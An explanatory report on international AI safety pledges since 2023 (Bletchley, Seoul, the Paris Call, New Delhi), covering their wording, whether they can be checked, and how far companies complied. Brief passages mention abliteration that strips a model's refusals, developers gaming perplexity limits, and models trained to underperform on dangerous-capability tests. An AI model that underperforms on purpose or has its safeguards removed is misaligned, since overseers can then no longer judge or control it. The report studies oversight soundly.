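# Why international AI safety commitments stall in practice, and which forms of cooperation help carry them out

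## What has been promised since 2023, and what counts as keeping a promise

International AI safety commitments are public promises by governments, companies or both about how they will develop, test and oversee AI. Nearly all are voluntary. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the severe harms people fear from it: help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. The promises began in 2023, some months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how that release raised doubts about leaving AI to existing regulators, and how Britain responded by setting up a testing institute and calling the first international summit on AI safety.

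Britain held that summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next one in 2027. Each summit so far has produced a declaration, a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. Companies also made separate pledges at Seoul and New Delhi.

### The White House, the G7 and Bletchley

The first promises came from companies, before the summits. In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more companies joined in September. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot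 do.

The G7 group of large advanced economies followed at the end of October 2023 with a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started that May under Japan's presidency. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, lists transparency, risk reporting and responsible behaviour across a system's life cycle among the code's expectations. Under an accompanying reporting framework, developers publish accounts of how they manage risk.

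The Bletchley Declaration followed within days. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 28 countries and the EU as signatories. The signatories agreed that frontier AI carries serious risks and promised to work together to understand and reduce them. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. At the same summit, governments and companies agreed that states should test next-generation models before release.

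Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. Staff might check, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, then share what they learn with the developer and other parts of government. Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, and the United States, Singapore, India and others followed. Most of these institutes cannot forbid a model's release.

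Several AI safety institutes have since changed their names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Singh and colleagues see both countries shifting their focus from earlier concerns such as bias towards national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

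The Seoul summit produced three main texts. In the first, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for governments to create or expand safety institutes and to link them in an international network. That network first met in November 2024. Sengupta names ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Commission, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African member. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again without the word "safety".

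In the second text, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

The third text came from companies, and it is the most detailed of the three. Sixteen developers signed at first, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, and the British government's page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records further signatories by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for such risks and what it does when it finds one. The full wording, which the policy archive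 AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what has to go into it:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them.
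3. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds, for instance changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security around its weights.
4. It lays down a procedure for the case where a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen. Its testers then have to measure how close each new model comes to that threshold, and the company must hold back any model that reaches it until filters and other safeguards reduce the danger. The company sets the threshold itself, with input from home governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and may later revise its approach as long as it explains the change publicly.

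The Seoul companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which contained little that was new. The list covers the same topics as the eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, and nine of Seoul's sixteen original signatories had already made those commitments.

### Paris and New Delhi

The focus of the summits began to change in Paris in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to the new name, in which "action", meaning largely the adoption of AI, had replaced "safety". About 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed a statement in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in DW, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

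The New Delhi declaration went further in the same direction. Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi, where the heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". Support was much wider than before. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues, writing later, count 92 countries. The supporters include the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

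These governments committed to little. The declaration has seven thematic parts, on subjects from skills to energy use. In a typical part, the signatories describe a goal and then "take note of" or "recognize" something connected with the summit. They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on affordable access to the basic resources for building AI; a Global AI Impact Commons, which collects uses of AI that other countries could copy; a network of scientific institutions; and principles for retraining workers. They recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tests, tools and good practice, and a set of principles on energy-efficient AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The declaration sets no deadline or budget and gives no body the job of following up. On security, the governments recognised its importance, along with that of "industry-led voluntary measures"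 and suitable policy frameworks. They said they would work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, and that they looked forward to turning their aspirations into concrete actions.

Signing the declaration also did not mean joining the schemes it lists. The charter had its own endorsers, and Singh and colleagues put them at 25 countries and international organisations. It is a voluntary framework, and most signatories of the declaration had only noted its existence. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary, nevertheless presents the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access.

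The companies made more definite promises. Thirteen developers, including Indian ones such as Sarvam AI as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two pledges. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregate statistics by the next summit on how people use their AI systems. According to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026), this is meant to help governments see how AI is affecting jobs and skills. The second is to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that developers have neglected, and to work together on tools and benchmarks for this testing. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

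The pledge on usage statistics sets a date and promises something outsiders can see, so they can check in 2027 whether the companies delivered. But neither pledge deals with severe risks, and a developer could fully keep both without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

### The Paris Call

The newest text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), returns to safety. It came out of a meeting of political leaders and AI executives that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and the sharing of information about serious incidents.

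The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and the text remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

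Comparing the Paris Call with New Delhi suggests a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they commit to do. The Asia Group credits New Delhi's non-binding approach with lowering the barriers to joining, and some ninety countries joined. The Paris Call is also voluntary, but its signatories would have to do more about dangerous models, and after a day a tenth as many governments had signed it. Two texts are not much to generalise from, and the Paris Call is only weeks old.

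### Declarations, pledges and treaties

All of these texts are political declarations or voluntary company pledges, not treaties. The Paris Call is a mixture of the two, since both heads of government and chief executives signed it.

In a declaration, governments state a shared position or intention. It takes effect when announced, without ratification, and a later government can drop it without any legal step. A government that ignores its declaration risks embarrassment and some loss of credibility with the other signatories. A voluntary company pledge works in much the same way, except that the audience is the public, customers, investors and regulators, and the company can usually rewrite it at will. Existing law may punish a company for misleading public statements, but a pledge does not normally give anyone a right to sue to enforce it.

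A treaty is an agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. Governments negotiate and sign the text, and each state then ratifies it through its own procedure, often a parliamentary vote. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force for them, and a state that breaks it has broken the law, even if no one can punish it. One example for AI is the 2024 Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Sengupta describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

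Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether states meant to create legal obligations, not on how strong its verbs are. The signatories of the Paris Call "commit" to many things but have no legal duty to do them. Companies are not parties to treaties, so a treaty on frontier AI would apply to OpenAI or Zhipu.ai only through the domestic law of the countries where they operate. Even a treaty, the most binding form of promise, therefore depends on what governments do at home afterwards.

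### From a pledge to a result

Several steps separate a promise from any reduction in danger, and the promise can fail at each one. The agreement at Bletchley that states should test new models before release is a useful example.

The first step is the text, which specifies who will test which models, for what, and by when. The second is domestic adoption, when a country or company makes someone responsible for carrying out the commitment. A government may do this through a law, a ministerial order or an agreement with a developer, while a company usually does it through a policy approved by senior management. The third step is resources. A testing institute needs money, computing power, access to the model early enough for the tests to be useful, and people who understand frontier models, whom AI companies also want to hire. The fourth is action, which includes both the tests and the developer's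 response to the results. The developer may repair the model, delay the release, or carry on as planned. The last step is the effect on risk, meaning whether people are less exposed to harm than they would otherwise have been. Domestic adoption, resources and action together make up implementation.

Real cases don't always follow this sequence. A government may set up an institute before it signs a declaration about institutes. The sequence still helps identify where a commitment failed. A country that signed but never passed a budget has a different problem from one whose institute runs excellent tests that developers ignore, and a remedy for the first problem won't help with the second.

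Evidence is also scarcer for the later steps in carrying out a commitment. Anyone can read the text and count the signatures, and laws and budgets are mostly public. But test results are often confidential, and nobody can directly measure how much catastrophic risk a given test removed. Claims of success therefore tend to rest on early steps, such as how many governments signed or how many companies published a document. Even keeping a plain record of follow-up takes deliberate effort. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, undertook to track what participants had agreed at each summit and where implementation stood in *Building Momentum*, written the week after the New Delhi summit.

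Such a record would mainly show compliance, meaning whether a signatory did what it promised, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is how much the commitment changed behaviour or risk compared with what would have happened without it. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023. Four months later, the company promised the White House that it would have insiders and outsiders test its models before release. If OpenAI then kept testing exactly as before, it complied fully, but the promise did not change its behaviour.

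A commitment can also have an effect without being kept. A company that promises a safety framework by February and publishes it in June has failed to comply, but the commitment still had an effect if the company would never have written the framework without it. A promise to continue an existing practice may also matter later, when competition gets fiercer and a company that had made no public promise would find it easier to cut its testing short. Whether it does is hard to establish empirically, because that requires knowing what the company would have done without the promise.

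The usual way to estimate a promise's effectiveness is to compare the same signatory before and after it, or to compare signatories with those who stayed out. Both comparisons can mislead. A company may change its behaviour because of new laws, customers' demands or its rivals' behaviour rather than the promise. Signatories often already meant to do what they promised, so they would look better than the others even if the promise had no influence. And where nearly every important government has signed, as in New Delhi, there are few non-signatories left to compare them with.

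Three barriers commonly make commitments hard to carry out: capacity, trust and coordination. A signatory may lack the money, staff, computing power or access to models that its promise requires. A government or company may hold back because it cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping their promises. Signatories may also work through separate forums, with different definitions and test methods, so that their efforts overlap or do not fit together.

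Some failures have other causes. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, stayed out of the Paris statement in 2025, signed in New Delhi and was missing from the Paris Call. It did not lack money or experts in any of those years, but it changed presidents in January 2025, and a promise that depends on the government of the day can lapse when that government leaves office. Domestic politics therefore needs examining separately, as does the wording of commitments, which determines whether there is anything to implement. A government that took note of a charter in New Delhi had nothing left to carry out once it had signed, so more money, trust or coordination would make no difference.

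## How pledges are worded and whether anyone can check them

The wording of a pledge determines whether a signatory has to do anything definite and whether outsiders can tell if it did. Almost any testing would satisfy a promise to test models responsibly, so nobody could prove a breach. But if a company promises to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit opens on 10 February 2025, anyone can check whether the document is out by then.

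### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, scholars of international law and politics, worked out a way to compare agreements in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They used three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds those who make it.
- Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
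- Delegation is how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

An agreement can rate high on one dimension and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and very detailed, but no court had authority over them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. Many technical standards are voluntary but specify measurements to the millimetre. AI pledges could in principle also be precise without being binding, if their signatories were willing.

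The Seoul company commitments of 2024 rate low on obligation because they are explicitly voluntary. Their precision is mixed. The full text in AGORA sets a deadline for publishing a framework, and a definition at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying testing before and during training, the use of outside evaluators' results, governments' input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society, and they make that judgment themselves. They promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by saying so.

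The companies delegated almost no oversight. They named nobody to receive the frameworks, judge their quality or decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each developer sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. At the same summit, governments promised to work on shared thresholds, which would have given outsiders a standard to apply. Without one, outsiders can check whether a framework exists and what it covers, but they have no agreed basis for saying that a threshold is too high.

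### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Canadian and Dutch lists of who signed the Paris Call disagree, and the Élysée's list adds another discrepancy. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French blog post, counted twelve states on the Élysée's list on 10 November, with Britain and Japan absent. The Dutch government's list, with nine states and nine companies, is safer to use because it comes directly from a signatory and is newer than Canada's.

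The wording of the Call also varies slightly between versions. In the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and Dutch versions add "verification" to that list, but the word appears nowhere else in the Call, and the signatories did not settle who would verify what.

The Call has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". The framework should cover cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Somebody would have to choose the tests and write the standards, but the signatories only "recognize the role" that existing networks, such as the International Network of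 safety institutes, can play in making results comparable, and they set no date for a first draft.

They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. Technomedia points out that if two laboratories reported the same test in the same way, an authority could compare their models and track the risk from one version to the next. But the format does not exist yet and the repository has no host. Each signatory also decides which of its findings are sensitive, so a developer could claim to have complied by publishing one harmless result a year.

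The second part, on responsibility, has the strongest language. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", meaning standards set or recognised by competent national authorities, which oversee compliance. The requirements therefore vary by country. In the EU, the AI Act already obliges makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run standardised tests and report serious incidents, so the promise mostly repeats existing law. In countries where no authority has set or recognised a standard, the promise does not yet require anything specific.

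Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last qualifier may be the most damaging, because a developer that gives outsiders no access could argue that continuing to give none is consistent with its existing practice.

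The shutdown clause is more definite. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can halt any model "within their control", even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. The Seoul commitments contained nothing like it. Outsiders could check whether a developer has such a mechanism, but only if they had access. The clause leaves open how fast the shutdown must work, what should trigger it and whether anyone will test it. A promise to stop every running copy within five minutes, and to demonstrate this to an outside observer twice a year, would close most of those gaps. The words "within their control" exclude other people's copies of a model whose weights have been released, because the developer cannot switch those off. On open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for instance by abliteration (editing the weights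 so that the model no longer refuses requests).

The third part is about incidents. President Macron announced on the day that everyone had committed to share alerts better after serious incidents, but the clause only says that signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". One inconclusive meeting would satisfy this clause. Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Anyone could check whether a given country has opened such a channel, though there is no deadline for doing so.

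The Paris Call rates as low as Seoul on obligation and lower on precision. It rates slightly higher on delegation because it at least includes national authorities and independent evaluators.

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped to organise a 2025 appeal for international "red lines" on AI, said the Call lacks teeth. This could mean that nobody is penalised for breaking the promises, or that the signatories agreed no common risk limits. The second fault seems more basic, because a penalty requires a rule that can be broken. In one respect the Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below thresholds they set themselves. The Paris signatories promised to be able to stop a model, but did not say when they would have to. Technomedia raises the question of who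 could make a developer delay a launch if an independent test revealed a danger, and the Call does not specify this.

### Rewriting one clause

The outside-evaluation clause shows what more precise wording would involve. Suppose the signatories applied it to every model that a developer releases as its most capable, starting on 1 July 2027. Suppose too that an evaluator counts as qualified and independent if a signatory's AI safety institute has listed it and it owns no stake in the developer. On 31 December 2027 a reviewer would ask three questions about each such model:

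1. Did a listed evaluator have at least 20 working days with the model before release? The evidence would be a signed statement from the evaluator, giving the dates, the version it tested and the kind of access it had.
2. Did the evaluator publish its findings within 30 days of release, leaving out only details that would help an attacker? The evidence would be the report, plus the contract clause that gives the evaluator the final say over its contents.
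3. Did the developer publish a reply to every serious finding before release, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing? The evidence would be the dated reply, and the evaluator's confirmation that it covers every serious finding.

Each question can be answered yes or no, and someone other than the developer supplies part of the evidence. After companies made the 2023 White House commitments, researchers similarly broke them into separate indicators and scored the companies on them.

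The rewrite has weaknesses. Twenty days is a guess, and developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the evaluator may test a different version from the one the public gets. A developer could also choose the most lenient evaluator on the list and still get a yes to all three questions, because they cover whether outside evaluation took place but not its quality.

They would also reveal a disagreement that the present wording hides. A developer may have to hold back a finished product for a month under the first question, while rivals launch theirs, and it gives up its veto over publication under the second. Some companies that signed the Paris Call might well have refused those terms.

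In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes deadlines that the White House's AI task force agreed in December 2026 for four promises developers had made in September. The companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. It is unknown what happens to a company that misses a deadline. Still, the deadlines will let the public ask in January whether each company has an evaluation partner and expect a yes or a no. But a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract before the evaluator has tested anything.

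### Why negotiators settle for vague text

The Dumfries House Principles are at the other extreme. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a September meeting at which King Charles brought AI leaders together at a Scottish estate, and the confidential talks that followed. The principles, as summarised in The Next Web's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), call for AI that benefits both humanity and nature, for care in developing the most advanced systems, for people to answer for the most serious decisions, and for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

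It is hard to imagine a developer admitting to breaking any of these principles. It is also unclear whether the companies signed them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only "participants" from such companies. It describes the aim as setting out values and limits for judging choices, not prescribing a regulatory system. The principles may achieve that aim, and it would be unfair to judge them as failed regulation. But press coverage has presented them as safety pledges, and as pledges they contain almost nothing that anyone could check. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said that engineers now had to put them into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a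 system's life.

Negotiators use vague wording because a joint text usually needs everyone's consent. Any participant can object to a phrase, so the phrases that remain tend to be ones each side can interpret in its own way. A government that wants outside testing and a company that wants to choose its own testers can both accept the phrase "where appropriate", but they will disagree again when somebody tries to carry out the promise.

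Scientific uncertainty is a better reason for loose wording. A test that reveals dangerous abilities in this year's models may be useless for next year's, and a precise promise to run it could tie up staff who should be developing a replacement. The Seoul companies cited the evolving state of the science when they reserved the right to change their approach. Abbott and Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that looser commitments let governments learn before they bind themselves. The ozone agreements developed this way, starting with the vague Vienna Convention and followed two years later by the Montreal Protocol, which added percentages and dates for cutting specific chemicals. The argument is much weaker for clauses that do not depend on the science, such as those naming a host for a repository or setting a date for opening a whistleblower channel.

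### Does stricter wording cost signatures?

The third common reason pledges are vague is that negotiators expect a strict text to drive signatories away. Roughly ninety countries backed the New Delhi declaration and only nine backed the stricter Paris Call, which appears to support that expectation. Other cases fit it less well.

CSIS counts 29 signatories at Bletchley and only 11 for the Seoul leaders' declaration, although the Seoul text was hardly stricter. Few countries were invited to the leaders' session at Seoul, and ministers from many more signed a second statement at the same summit. China and India signed the mild Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States reportedly objected to the statement's subjects, including its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity,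 diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance", which would mean that Britain refused to sign because the text was too vague. That explanation is open to doubt, since Britain signed the even vaguer New Delhi declaration a year later.

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems in September 2026, and that France did not join them. Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris Call, which attracted fewer than half as many governments. A text's organiser, and governments' willingness to join that organiser, seem to matter as well as its content.

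The companies fit the theory least well. Sixteen originally signed the Seoul commitments, which included a deadline and a promise to stop if a risk proved unmanageable. Nine are on the Dutch list for the looser Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI accepted the stricter Seoul text but are missing from the Paris one, as Technomedia notes. American politics had changed in between, which may explain much of this. Companies may also object more to delegation than to precision. At Seoul they made fairly exact promises about thresholds that they would set and test themselves. The Paris Call is vaguer, but it brings in national authorities, independent evaluators and liability for large-scale damage.

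These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of wording. They are consistent with strict wording deterring some signatories, probably governments more than companies, but they do not show that every added date or definition does so. The effect may also depend on whether everyone has to sign the same terms. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict between wide membership and demanding terms arises when all members must adopt the same policy, and can disappear when they may commit to different levels. For AI, this would suggest a general declaration open to all, with a precise annex for those willing to accept it.

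### What a limit has to measure

Common risk limits, which the Paris Call lacks, need a number or a test that everyone accepts. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

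Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece, and before each new piece it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A good model gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* actual words, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, or 256, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a capability limit would be a minimum score that models may not go below without extra safeguards.

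Perplexity appeals to negotiators because it is a single number that takes little computation, and two parties with the same model and passage will get the same result. Models that predict text better have also tended to be more capable in general. A limit defined by perplexity would be far more precise than anything in the Seoul or Paris texts.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

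The first objection is that perplexity may not be a valid measure of what people worry about. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This can make the model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Giving it tools or more time to reason can have the same effect. Perplexity would not reflect any of these improvements.

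Developers might game the test because they would want to look weaker than they are. A developer could, for example, make a model spread its probabilities more evenly across possible words. This would raise the model's perplexity without changing its first choice of word, so the model would keep much of its usefulness. The result also depends on which passages the testers choose and how a model divides text into pieces, so the parties would have to agree on both in advance.

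A limit can change what developers do without reducing the risk. If only text prediction counts towards the limit, a laboratory close to it has a reason to put its effort into training that does not count, such as reinforcement learning. Its models would become more capable while its reported number stayed the same.

By contrast, a Seoul threshold such as "gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen" describes the danger directly, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a model has reached it. A workable limit would have to be as relevant as that threshold and as repeatable as perplexity. Negotiators might get closer by having an outside body test the model, with its tools attached, on a secret and regularly changed set of dangerous tasks. Developers could still train a model to underperform on such tasks, so the testers would need enough access to detect this.

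## How far companies have kept their pledges

The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 have the longest record, and researchers have studied them in the most detail. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to score the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

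The researchers took the wording of each question from the commitments and defined what would count as a yes. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. A company earned the point if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not journalism or leaks.

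Two researchers independently scored all 480 questions and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree on about half, so the scores involved a good deal of judgment. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments vary even more widely:

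| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by insiders and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

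The top figure overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them made no audio or image generators, and most of these automatically got the points for marking such content. The other eight averaged 84%. On testing, which matters most for severe risks, seven companies had published evidence of tests by their own staff, and eight had published evidence of tests by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every risk area in the commitment.

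Companies were scored on how they protect model weights, with one point for each of three measures: keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. The 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Google and Amazon earned one each, and the other eleven earned none.

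The paper also gives a figure of 23%, because Palantir has all three points in the score tables. That would make the total 11 out of 48 points, with ten companies at zero. But Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies that scored zero and write that no company got full marks, so 17% fits their account better. The three disputed points change the overall average by less than one percentage point.

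### Reading a zero

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. Several of the sixteen companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Salesforce pays outsiders who find security flaws, but it got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covers its AI systems.

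At least one company earned the point on each of the three weight-security questions, so some disclosure is evidently possible, and the need for secrecy can't justify every score of zero.

A positive score can also overstate how well a company has kept a pledge. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And a company can publish a good description of a procedure that its staff skip when a launch is close.

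The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. About three percentage points of this gap come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information on risks and generally gave its members a point for belonging. More importantly, the members include the largest frontier developers, which have bigger safety teams and more to report. Some were already testing for dangerous abilities before they signed, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

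The first companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The study measures documented compliance, but it can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that refused to sign.

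The data are also almost two years old, and the frontier developers have since replaced the models the researchers scored. Several companies published their first safety frameworks a few weeks after the cut-off date. The scores therefore cover only the pledge's first seventeen months.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline of 10 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Twenty companies had signed the pledge by then.

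Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection from the United States, Mistral from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. xAI's document was still a draft; the final version is dated 20 August 2025.

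Four of the twenty companies had joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The British government was still adding names to its public list three days before the deadline, so 01.AI and MiniMax may have had little time to meet it. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had nearly nine months.

The total was still twelve in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, covers some of the companies up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by then. Twelve out of twenty is therefore the best estimate for late 2026, though one of the other companies without a framework could have published one since December 2025.

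Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers submit frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. Submitting a framework there would satisfy the code but not the promise to publish.

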